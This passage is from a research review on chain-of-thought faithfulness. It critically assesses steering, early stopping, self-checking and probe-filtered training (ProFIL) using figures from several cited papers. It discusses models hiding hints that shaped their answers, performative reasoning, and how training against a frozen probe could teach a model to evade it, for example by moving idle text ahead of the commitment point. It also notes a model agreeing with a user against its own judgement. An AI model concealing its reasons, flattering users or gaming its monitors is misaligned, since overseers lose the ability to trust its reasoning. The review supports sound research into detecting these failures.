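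Early stopping also doesn't make the remaining text more faithful. On the "New World Order" question, a 90% threshold would have given the reader option B with no reasoning. If a planted hint had produced the answer, the method would return the hinted answer sooner and cut any later mention of the hint.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the exact stopping point matters. They identified steps where the logit lens reading jumped sharply towards the correct answer, then compared cutting the chain just before and just after the jump on the 73 chains where both were possible. Cutting before the jump was no better than cutting at a nearby step (−2.7 percentage points, well within chance), while cutting after it was 13.7 points better. This fits the idea that the model reaches its answer at the jump. Using the jump as a stopping rule would require knowing the correct answer in advance,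 though, because the reading tracks that answer's token.

Other methods shorten the reasoning by steering. *VERS* (2026) describes two, ASC and Manifold Steering. ASC adds the average difference between the activations of long and short chains of thought. Manifold Steering uses a direction associated with reflection and filters out noise by restricting that direction to a small subspace of the model's activations. Both change how much the model writes in general, whereas a probe responds to the particular question. The reduction in length is easy to overstate when a method makes the model try out answers along the way. *VERS* counts the discarded trial answers of one such method, DEER, as part of its output.

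### Steering towards disclosure

Steering a model towards mentioning a hint first requires a direction that separates responses that mention it from those that don't. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found such directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models. They reported that steering restored mentions of the hint in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%.

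Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether this kind of steering still works when the model, the questions or the hint change. They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and BBH (a collection of varied reasoning tasks). Each prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a way to exploit the grader, or an improperly obtained insider tip.

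In their basic method, they ran the model on training prompts with hints, and a second language model (GPT-5-nano) labelled each chain of thought by whether it mentioned the hint. The steering vector is the average activations of the responses that mentioned the hint minus the average of those that didn't, the same kind of subtraction Cox and colleagues used to steer answers. While the model answers a new question, the method scales this vector to a length α, which sets how strongly it steers the model, and adds it at one layer for every token the model generates. The main results use α = 5.

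They also built vectors in three other ways. One replaces the model's own responses with template sentences that mention or ignore the hint. The other two search for the vector that makes a chosen text most likely. In one, the text mentions the specific hint, and in the other, it only expresses an intention to consider the hints in the problem.

Steering can remove mentions as well as add them, so Nguyen and colleagues report the net change. Occhipinti and colleagues instead count recoveries only among responses that had lacked a mention, and report losses separately. For example, with the professor hint on GPQA, 45% of Gemma 3 12B's responses did not mention the hint before steering, and steering added a mention to 22% of all responses. That is a recovery rate of about 49%, slightly above the 46% in the earlier paper. But steering also removed the mention from 16% of all responses, so the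 net gain was only 6 percentage points.

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B with the professor hint. "Hidden use" is the share of responses choosing the hinted answer that never mention the hint.

| Test | Gained a mention | Lost a mention | Net change | Hidden use before | Hidden use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% | 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% | 37% |
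| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% | 5% |

The MMLU result is the best evidence that steering can make a model disclose a hint, but the sample is small. The model chose the hinted answer on about a third of the 160 questions, so the drop from 31% to 5% is a change from roughly 16 responses to roughly 3. The same rates imply that more than half of the added mentions of the hint came when the model did not choose the hinted answer. Those mentions may be honest, since a model can consider a hint and reject it, but they don't reveal a hidden influence on the answer.

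Steering hardly changed how often the model followed the hint. On MMLU the rate went from 32% to 35%, and on GPQA, across all four hints, from 71% to 70%. This suggests that the vector didn't increase mentions simply by drawing the model's attention to the hint and making it more persuasive. But it also means that the model kept giving the same wrong answers, so steering helped only readers who check the reasoning.

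Choosing the hinted option is a reasonable sign here that a model used the hint, though not proof. On GPQA, the hinted option accounted for about 80% of the Gemma models' errors, compared with the roughly one third expected from ordinary mistakes. As side effects, the intervention lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points and made incoherent or repetitive responses 2–3 points more common on average.

In the other two models, the intervention barely changed the share of responses mentioning the hint. Across the four hints on GPQA, that share went from 52% to 51% for Gemma 3 4B and from 47% to 48% for Qwen3.5 9B. With the metadata hint, hidden use rose from 33% to 46% for Gemma and from 36% to 50% for Qwen. Each of those figures comes from only 50 to 100 responses, so some of the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the method is safe to apply to a new model without testing.

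Where steering worked, the choice of vector made little difference. A vector built from one hint worked about as well on a second hint as one built from that second hint. All four construction methods gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. For Qwen3.5 9B, vectors built from BBH and MMLU had no effect on those tests but increased mentions on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mainly on where the vector is used and much less on its source.

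These vectors may all capture a general tendency to mention what is in the prompt, but the ones found by searching were almost at right angles to the ones found by averaging, and they worked equally well. Tripling the strength also made little difference, with gains on MMLU of 28, 26 and 28 points at α = 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If such different vectors and strengths have the same effect, a random vector might have it too. The experiments didn't include random vectors of the same length, which Cox and colleagues had used as a control when they steered models towards wrong answers. Random vectors would probably remove many mentions as well as add them, and on MMLU steering removed few, so I expect these vectors to do better than random ones, but testing this is still the obvious next experiment.

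The effect of steering usually depends on its strength. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used steering to improve a different kind of faithfulness, which is how well a model's response sticks to a document it has been given. Steering raised the rate of faithful responses from 76% to 93% on 100 test items. In a finer test on a smaller set, the benefit peaked and then collapsed at about twice the best strength. Anyone using such a vector would have to find the right strength for their own model, and might not notice when it stopped being right.

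How well probes detected disclosure also did not predict how well steering changed it. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a response would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the probes performed slightly better on the grader hint than on the others, with an AUROC of 0.66, yet steering had its smallest effect there, a net gain of 1 point. For the insider tip, the AUROC was 0.64 and the gain was 18 points. The probes are poor evidence for or against a link, since they fit their training data perfectly but did little better than guessing on new GPQA questions.

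A mention of the hint is also weak evidence that the model disclosed its influence. A model could write that a professor favours option B, then argue for B on other grounds without stating that the professor's opinion decided its answer. GPT-5-nano would label this a mention, and nobody checked its labels against human judgements. The steering experiments also didn't test whether the model accurately explained how the hint led to the answer, which Barez and colleagues also require.

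### Steering towards correct reasoning

If activations reveal whether a model's reasoning is going well, pushing them towards "going well" might improve the reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) tested this with ChainSearch, a task based on the numbers round of the game show *Countdown*. The model has to reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing six given numbers, using each at most once.

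The model writes down every move and the numbers it has left. When it gives up on a sequence of moves, it writes BACK and returns to an earlier position. For example, if the numbers are 2, 5 and 10 and the target is 20, multiplying 2 by 10 is a good move because it reaches the target. Adding 2 and 5 is a bad move because it leaves 7 and 10, which can't make 20, so the model has to go back.

This gives researchers a definition of being on the right track that a program can check at every step, which they lack for ordinary reasoning. A position is "reachable" if some sequence of further moves leads to the target. The researchers also labelled each chain by whether its final expression was correct.

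(Their own illustration of an unreachable position is mistaken. They start from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 with a target of 425, and write that multiplying 6 by 75 to get 450 makes the target unreachable without going back. But 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10) = 425. The slip may affect only the illustration, and it has no bearing on the labels for final answers.)

The team trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters from scratch on this game. It solved 71% of new problems, which left many mistakes to fix. Because the model is small, they could search for useful directions at many layers, components and positions in the text, which would take a great deal of compute in a large model.

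Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC above chance early in the chain and about 0.94 by the end. The early predictions are more interesting, because by the end the model has usually written down whether it reached the target, and a person reading the text could make much the same prediction. However, the early predictions may partly reflect how hard each problem is.

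The researchers then built steering vectors in three ways. They took the direction the probe had learned, and the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect chains. They also searched directly for a vector that made a correct final expression more likely:

v* = argmin over v of L(M(h + v), a)

Here M is the model with its weights frozen, h is its activations at the chosen place, a is a correct answer, and L is the model's error in predicting that answer. This last method is an important control because it searches for a vector that causes correct answers, whereas the first two could fail because they found directions that correlate with correctness without causing it.

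None of the vectors helped consistently. The table shows results from steering the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, on 256 test problems.

| How the vector was made | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct search | 5 | 3 |
| Probe direction, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

The first two rows are among the best results in the comparison. Steering before every calculation changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Changing the layer, the strength or the sign of the vector didn't produce a reliable gain either. With 256 problems, the experiment could easily miss an improvement of one or two percentage points, but an effect large enough to repair much of the model's reasoning would have been noticeable.

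Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a more complicated structure than a single direction can capture. A simpler explanation is that the same vector is added whatever the problem, while the right move depends on the numbers. A direction can encode that the search is going badly without containing any information about which two numbers to combine next. Pushing the activations along it would then change that signal without improving the search.

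If this explanation is right, steering should work better when the desired change is the same for every problem, and there is some evidence that it does. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering general habits, such as how often a model reflects or switches approach, improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues could make a model follow or disregard a particular written step, which is useful once somebody knows the step is right. Neither kind of steering supplies the missing calculation. A larger model might look for another approach when given a signal that it is going wrong, and an experiment on a 3-million-parameter model can't rule that out.

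### Asking the model to check its work

A user without access to activations can ask the model to check its reasoning. Li and colleagues tried this on 40 questions from each test. After the model finished its chain of thought, they added the words "Wait, let me verify each step..." and let it continue.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 0% | 40% |
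| Qwen 3.5 9B, logical deduction | 27.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrOntoQA (simple logic puzzles) | 87.5% | 65% |

The starting scores on GPQA-Diamond are suspiciously low, which casts doubt on gains that look far better than anything steering achieved. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, and the chance of guessing all 40 questions wrong is about 1 in 100,000. Nguyen and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 73% on the broader GPQA set without any hint or self-check. Most likely, many first responses ended without an answer the scoring program could read, and the extra text gave the model another chance to state one. If so, most of the improvement is in the format of the response.

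The drop on PrOntoQA is weak evidence too, because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and Li and colleagues made many such comparisons across four models. They suggest that checking can do harm when the model has already committed strongly to an answer. This is plausible, since a prompt to look for mistakes may lead a model to find ones that aren't there. Averaged over the tests, self-checking raised scores by 20.0 points for Qwen, 9.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 3.2 for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B.

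Another experiment used majority voting, in which the model answers each question three times with some randomness and the most common answer is chosen. On average, this had no effect or made results slightly worse. On one task, which involved tracking objects as people swap them, the distilled R1 model's score fell from 85% to 27.5%.

Li and colleagues interpret this collapse as a sign that the model's reasoning is fragile when its output is randomised. But a vote among three independent responses would do this badly only if each response were right just a third of the time or so. In a separate check with similar randomness, a smaller model from the same family scored 97% on another test, compared with 95% without randomness. A fault in how the program collected or counted the votes would explain the collapse at least as well.

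Even a successful check or vote would improve only the answer. If the model took 33 from the user, all three responses may repeat it, and a check may add more text defending it. Li's team measured accuracy in these trials, so their results don't show whether the added text helped produce the corrected answers or described more accurately how the model reached them.

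## Can training against an internal detector remove fake reasoning?

Steering a model, stopping it early or asking it to check its work doesn't change its weights, so these methods have to be repeated for every response. Researchers have therefore tried to change the weights by training models to write less fake reasoning. Some use an internal detector as part of the training signal, and others reward a behaviour that faithful reasoning should produce.

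ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), the method that *Drop the Act* introduced, uses a detector. It targets only performative reasoning.

### How the filter works

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program called a verifier checks each answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. ProFIL builds on a common version of this method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. ProFIL withholds credit for a correct attempt if a probe finds too much performative text in it.

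The probe's training data were chains of thought from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this training. Forced answering gave the commitment point c of each chain, here the first step that yields the correct answer, and every later step counted as performative. For a chain of T steps (at least two), the performativity ratio is

(T − c) / (T − 1)

In one chain on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model could give the answer at step 5 but wrote 11 steps, so the ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. A chain that never yields the correct answer gets a ratio of 0, so a long argument for a wrong answer suggested by the user would usually count as faithful.

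Steps that correct a mistake are not labeled performative. In one problem, the model must work out how far outside a dragon's reach Polly can stand and still hit it with a javelin. If stopped after its first step, the model would have answered 1,200 feet. It then subtracted the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and got the correct answer of 200 feet, so only the third step, which restates that answer, is labeled performative. The performative label also applies when the model verifies a correct answer rather than just repeating it, even though the model had no way of knowing that the check was unnecessary.

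The detector is an attention probe, like the one Boppana and colleagues used, and it predicts these labels from two layers of the base model. Its AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.991 on the four sets of problems. From then on, both the probe and the copy of the base model it reads stay frozen. During training, the frozen copy reads each attempt, the probe scores every step, and a program averages the scores into p̄. The filter then applies twice:

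r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, otherwise 0

A = (r̃ − μ) / σ if p̄ < τ, otherwise 0

Here r is the verifier's reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), τ is the threshold, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r̃ over all attempts at the problem. A is the advantage, which sets how strongly training makes an attempt more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). Suppose a model makes four attempts and the threshold is 0.5:

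| Attempt | Reward | Mean probe score | Filtered reward | Advantage | Advantage in ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | −1.73 |

The filtered rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the filter changed only the reward, attempt 1 would have an advantage of −1, and training would discourage a correct but long-winded solution as much as a wrong one. Also setting its advantage to zero makes training ignore that attempt. But its zero reward still lowers the group's mean, which gives attempts 2 and 3 higher advantages than they would get in ordinary GRPO.

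The filter also discards correct attempts, which matters most when the model rarely succeeds. When the model was solving 11% of a set of programming problems during training, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 59% of its attempts. The paper advises lowering the threshold in such cases to avoid removing too many attempts, but lowering it removes more. The threshold was 0.2 for programming and 0.5 for everything else.

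### What the reductions amount to

The paper's main claim is that ProFIL reduced performative reasoning by 11–100% while preserving or improving accuracy. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for MMLU-Redux and ToolUse, which requires calling external tools. The table compares ordinary GRPO with ProFIL, using accuracy at the end of training.

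| Test | Performative reasoning | Accuracy | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 → 0 of 500 chains | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35 → 10 of 131 chains | 21.4% → 18.3% | 12,382 → 11,875 |
| ToolUse | average ratio 0.527 → 0.468 | 52.9% → 55.9% | 1,248 → 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux | 8 → 4 of 500 chains | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 |

(The paper gives decimals such as 0.267 for LiveCodeBench, which is 35 out of 131.)

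The 100% reduction on GSM8K is a difference of only three chains, which could easily be chance. The two confidence intervals, 0.2% to 1.7% and 0% to 0.8%, overlap, although the paper describes them as non-overlapping. The halving on MMLU-Redux is a difference of four chains. It disappears when the probe has to be at least 50% confident, and chains on that benchmark became slightly longer. On ToolUse, the average ratio barely changed, but the number of chains with almost no performative text rose from 2 to 10 out of 68. In eight cases the model thought once and then called the tool, compared with one case under ordinary GRPO.

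LiveCodeBench is therefore the main evidence, and a fall from 35 chains to 10 is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. The size of the fall depends on how confident the probe must be for a chain to count as performative. In the paper's sensitivity check, the fall is 17% with a cutoff of 0.05 (from 0.489 to 0.405) and 60% with a cutoff of 0.5. None of the four cutoffs gives the headline 72%. With the cutoff at 0.5, 17 of the 131 chains still counted as performative, so ProFIL did not eliminate highly performative chains, although the paper says it did.

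Each result also comes from a single training run, so ProFIL's confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. *Why2Speak* repeated one training objective with three random seeds and found more variation between those runs than between different objectives.

The claim about accuracy holds on LiveCodeBench only when comparing each run's best score during training, which was 37% for ProFIL and 30% for ordinary GRPO. At the end of training, the ProFIL model solved 24 problems and the GRPO model solved 28. Neither comparison is strong evidence of a difference, but there is reason to expect ProFIL to reduce accuracy somewhat. Under ordinary GRPO, the third of chains with the highest probe scores had an accuracy of about 33%, and the third with the lowest had about 9%. The paper calls performative text a "confidence ritual" that follows success. By definition, a chain has to reach the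 correct answer before any of it can be performative, so this pattern is almost guaranteed, and a filter on such text will mostly discard successful attempts.

Shortening chains doesn't by itself explain ProFIL's drop in performative text, at least with the one length penalty tested. The paper includes a control model trained with a penalty for every character it wrote. Its chains were the shortest of the three models', averaging 11,349 characters, but the share of performative chains rose from 0.267 to 0.374, compared with 0.076 for ProFIL. This can happen because the penalty applies equally to useful and idle text. For example, a ten-step chain with a commitment point at step 6 has a ratio of 4/9, or 0.44. If the model drops three steps of working from before that point, the ratio rises to 4/6, or 0.67, even though the idle text is unchanged.

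A larger problem is that the main measure comes from the same probe the model was trained to score low on, so the scores should be low whatever happens to the model's reasoning. Further checks in the paper give good evidence that the text itself changed. The GSM8K probe, which wasn't used in the LiveCodeBench training, also found less performative text there. A language model that saw only the chains and a written definition of faithfulness rated 49% of them faithful under ordinary GRPO and 73% under ProFIL. (The main text and the conference abstract name this judge as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the appendix gives the same percentages for GPT-4.1.)

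One of the changes was in formatting. In 31 of 43 highly performative chains, the model had started a new section with a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation" and gone back over finished work. Such sections appeared in 2 of 72 faithful chains and in none of ProFIL's chains. Removing these sections is useful, but it achieves less than making the model's reasoning faithful in general.

The paper also concludes that steering can't replace training, because no steering strength brought the ratio below ProFIL's 0.076. But the ratio in that experiment was already 0.080 without steering, so there was little left to remove. The experiment doesn't show what steering would do to a model that starts at 0.267.

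### The puzzle of the MMLU baseline

Only 8 of 500 chains on MMLU-Redux counted as performative before ProFIL, yet Boppana's team found reasoning on the same test to be largely performative. The results differ partly because Boppana's rate of 0.417 for R1 compares how fast two accuracy curves rise, and is not the share of chains that were performative. The nearest equivalent to the 8 of 500 is the 215 of 522 chains in which the team's probe predicted R1's answer with high confidence from start to finish.

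The models also differ greatly in size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while ProFIL's model for this test has 7 billion and was trained to imitate R1. Boppana and colleagues tested the same small model and found that their probe's accuracy stayed flat for much of the chain and rose late. A small model can answer fewer questions immediately, so it has to work out more of them. ProFIL's definition also sets the ratio to 0 when the model never reaches the correct answer, and the model got 38% of these questions wrong.

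Even together, these differences don't explain a figure as low as 1.6%. With four options, a model that guessed at the first cut would be right a quarter of the time, and each of those chains would have a ratio of 1, so the share of performative chains should be well above 1.6% by the paper's definition. The reported figure is more likely the share of chains that the probe scored above some threshold. It is weak evidence of how much MMLU reasoning is performative, and a reduction from such a low start is weak evidence of whether ProFIL could fix the problem in a model like R1.

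### Does the detector still work afterwards?

A detector's reading can fall because the model has stopped the behaviour or because the behaviour now takes a form the detector misses. Training against the detector rewards both equally. In the second case, the fault remains and developers can no longer use the detector to find it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued in 2025 that one should train only on a model's output and never on the technique used to inspect how the model produced it.

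*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes this concern seriously but argues that nobody knows how often it comes true. It argues that training should take the easiest route available, so a detector has to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn, but doesn't have to be impossible to fool. It considers repeatedly retraining the probe during training more worrying, because this selects for models that no probe can read, whereas after training against a frozen probe, developers might still be able to fit a new one. A commenter disagreed about reinforcement learning in particular, and expected a model trained that way to learn to evade many probes at once.

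ProFIL's probe reads the activations of the frozen base model as that model processes the text, so the model in training can't lower its score by changing its activations alone and has to change what it writes. *Drop the Act* presents the frozen copy as a departure from earlier work at the interpretability company Goodfire, but Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) had already run its reward probes on a frozen base model.

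The remaining route is to change the text. A model could learn wording that carries on as before but happens to score lower, or it could move its idle text. If a model solves a problem at step 6 of 10 and then writes four empty steps, its ratio is 0.44, but if it writes the four empty steps first and solves the problem at step 10, its ratio is 0. There is no direct evidence that ProFIL's model did this, but its average length on LiveCodeBench fell by only 4%, so some of the text may have moved.

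*Drop the Act* audits the frozen probe on LiveCodeBench chains from before, during and after training. It compares the probe's scores with labels from forced answering to check whether the probe still ranked performative chains higher. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 throughout, which is surprisingly high given that it was 0.928 on the base model's own chains. The paper concludes that the model stopped writing performative text rather than learning to hide it.

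The audit shows that the probe and forced answering still agreed after training, on one of the four tests. It can't detect idle text that has moved ahead of the commitment point, because both methods would pass it. It also tests only the ranking of chains, whereas the filter depends on a fixed cutoff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that a probe's ranking can survive training while its cutoff fails. The probe was fitted to a model before reinforcement learning, to give positive scores to problems with a derivable answer and negative scores to those without one. In ten runs that ended in collapse, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13 after training, and the others between +22 and +27. Both averages were above zero, so the original cutoff would no longer have separated them. That probe read the trained model's own activations, so ProFIL's may drift less, but a high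 AUROC wouldn't show whether it had drifted.

A second, more informative check used a new probe fitted to the updated model's activations, which training could have altered. It showed a similar fall, from 0.290 to 0.069, making it less likely that the model kept faking its reasoning in a way that only the frozen probe missed.

Prasad's team reached a similar result with a different fault. They rewarded a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model for retracting or correcting false claims, using probes to judge whether it had done so. After training, the probes chose among possible corrections equally well whether they read the original model or the trained one. The team thinks learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and that more training might change this. Neither experiment tested whether other interpretability tools still worked on the trained model, or whether a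 developer could still detect a fault the probe wasn't meant to find.

### Training on behaviour instead

The simplest alternative is to reward correct answers on problems hard enough that the model needs its written reasoning. Anthropic tried this in 2025 on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using difficult math and programming problems. At first the model disclosed the hints it used more often, with relative gains of 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. Disclosure then leveled off, and further training never raised it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

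Later comparisons between models give mixed results on whether such training helps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that it was the best predictor of whether a model's answer needed its written steps. On mathematics, the steps were necessary in 91% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 but only 4% for DeepSeek's general-purpose V3.2. The pattern also held for OpenAI's models, but not for Grok or Gemini. *RFEval* (2026), which tests whether a model's reasoning stays coherent after someone inserts a flawed argument, found that reinforcement learning can reduce this coherence, since a correct answer earns the reward even if the text before it makes no sense. Both findings could be right, because a model can need its written steps without keeping them coherent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that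 no current method reliably improves faithfulness on broader measures.

Researchers have also trained directly for reliance on the written steps. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a chain with an irrelevant fact, rewritten in the same style, and let the model continue. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer a:

s = log p(a | question, original chain) − log p(a | question, changed chain)

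A score of 1 means the answer became about 2.7 times less likely. They keep the changed chains that score between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean the model ignored the change and higher ones that it wrote nonsense. Then they fine-tune the model on the text that followed the inserted fact, adding the correct answer to the higher-scoring examples. A setting controls how much weight that answer gets. The results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K show the trade-off:

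| Weight on the correct answer | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 39% |
| Half | 1.81 | 82% |
| Full | 1.33 | 87% |
| Comparison model, trained only on answers | 0.58 | 90% |

With full weight, scores rose for all three models on all three tests. Some of the percentages make the change look larger than it was. The largest, a rise of 1,722%, was from 0.03 to 0.58. Replacing a step had made almost no difference to how likely the answer was, and after the change it made the answer 1.8 times less likely. The comparison model had also trained on answers without any reasoning, which may have taught it to ignore its reasoning. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the two error ranges don't overlap.

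It isn't clear that this kind of dependence is desirable. One question included the facts that happy hardcore is upbeat dance music and that funerals are sombre, and the model had to judge whether playing it at a funeral would be unusual. Changing any step of the original model's reasoning had no effect on its answer. After LIFT, replacing one step with an irrelevant fact made the right answer about 20 times less likely, even though the question still contained everything the model needed. The training examples are continuations from bad steps, so a model may learn to follow errors it would previously have detected. The effect isn't limited to inserted facts, since scores also rose on two other measures, including one that cuts the chain short. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

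*Why2Speak* took the same general approach, rewarding a model when disturbing its chain of thought changed its decision, but found no measurable gain in faithfulness. The paper suggests that the decision depended mostly on whether a block of reasoning was present, so the model could earn the reward without using the reasoning's content.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes which connections inside the model are strengthened by the rewards, without changing the rewards themselves or scoring faithfulness during training. One version, the gradient mask, lets the model compute its answer as usual but blocks the learning signal along the attention connections that run directly from the answer back to the prompt. Training can then strengthen the route through the chain of thought more than the direct route. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, methods of this kind made it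 easier to see in the text when models used hints or cheated on programming tasks. Because there is no detector, the model can't learn to evade one. However, the block is incomplete, since the answer can still draw on activations at the positions of the written reasoning, and those can contain information from the prompt that is missing from the text. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention to guide reinforcement learning, with a signal for how much the reasoning contributes to the answer.

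The largest gains come from counterfactual simulation training, which trains a model to disclose what influenced its answer. Hase and Potts (2026) developed the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The model answers the same question with and without a cue, such as a user's opinion. A second language model, the simulator, sees the version with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts what the first model would have said without the cue. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

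A model couldn't pass this test by always confessing, because it would mislead the simulator whenever the cue had made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore measure success by

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared),

which is zero if the simulator gives the same verdict every time. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. The method also worked on types of cue that were not in the training data. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning with the same test took more than ten. The cost was usually 1–2 points of accuracy.

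The improvement has clear limits. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations of a question, such as asking it about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the gain came entirely from more consistent answers, rather than from the reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these general variations, and training on the variations didn't help with cues. A developer would apparently have to anticipate each kind of influence that the model should disclose.

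The method also doesn't remove the influence itself. In one example, a user says she ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and that she thinks it was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion and agreed with her, but didn't admit that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so. But it also wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and it gave her the same answer as before.

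## Why does detecting a failure not guarantee a way to fix it?

A probe can detect every failure without providing a way to fix any of them. Suppose a model has to flag patient messages that describe a medical hazard, and its activation for each message consists of just two numbers, x and y. The number x is 1 if the message describes a hazard and 0 otherwise. The model flags the message whenever y is above zero, regardless of x.

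| Message | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1 | 2 | Flagged |
| Two medicines that are dangerous together | 1 | −1 | Not flagged |
| Request for a repeat prescription | 0 | −3 | Not flagged |

A probe that reads x classifies all three messages correctly. Steering along the probe's direction adds to x, which the model doesn't use, so the dangerous medicines stay unflagged however strong the steering is. Adding 2 to y would fix the miss. Adding 4 would also fix it, but would make the model flag the repeat prescription too.

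The knowledge-action gap is the difference between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses to produce its output. The gap is as wide as possible here because x and y are completely separate. In a real model, each activation has thousands of numbers, and the directions that carry a signal may overlap fully, partly or not at all with the directions that drive the output.

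### Readable signals and causes in real models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to give false answers to true-or-false statements and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the weights of an existing truth probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists.

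Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

The separation is weaker than these figures suggest. On statements the team hadn't used for the ranking, the shared features changed 12% of answers and the probe's own features 8.5%. The team also picked 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on both the probe's weights and how active each feature is. Removing those changed 17.6% of answers. Some of the features that looked important from the weights alone probably did little because they were rarely active.

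An intervention can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but accuracy did not improve.

A signal that is hard to read can still strongly affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models that count objects. Changing the object tokens in the middle layers could flip the answer, even though probes could read the count only weakly there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but changing the tokens had no effect, probably because the model had already finished collecting information from them. Researchers often steer at the layer where their probe works best, but this result suggests that the signal may no longer affect the answer there.

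### Copies, counterweights and damage

Steering can fail even when it targets a signal the model uses, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text-based maze, reasoning before each move. In three cases, the model correctly answered in a separate question that a wall blocked its way, but still chose to walk into it.

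The team could use the last 12 tokens of an unfinished chain of thought to predict how firmly the model favoured one move. But steering those tokens towards a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the tokens' entire state at one layer with the state from a different decision redirected 20.8% of moves. Editing the text worked far better. When the team added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its confidence in its eventual move had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95%.

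Redundancy would explain the contrast, as it may in the patching experiments by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. Patching 12 tokens at one layer doesn't change any of the model's earlier text supporting its original move. The steering result is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the readable signal was how firmly the model had decided, not which move it had chosen.

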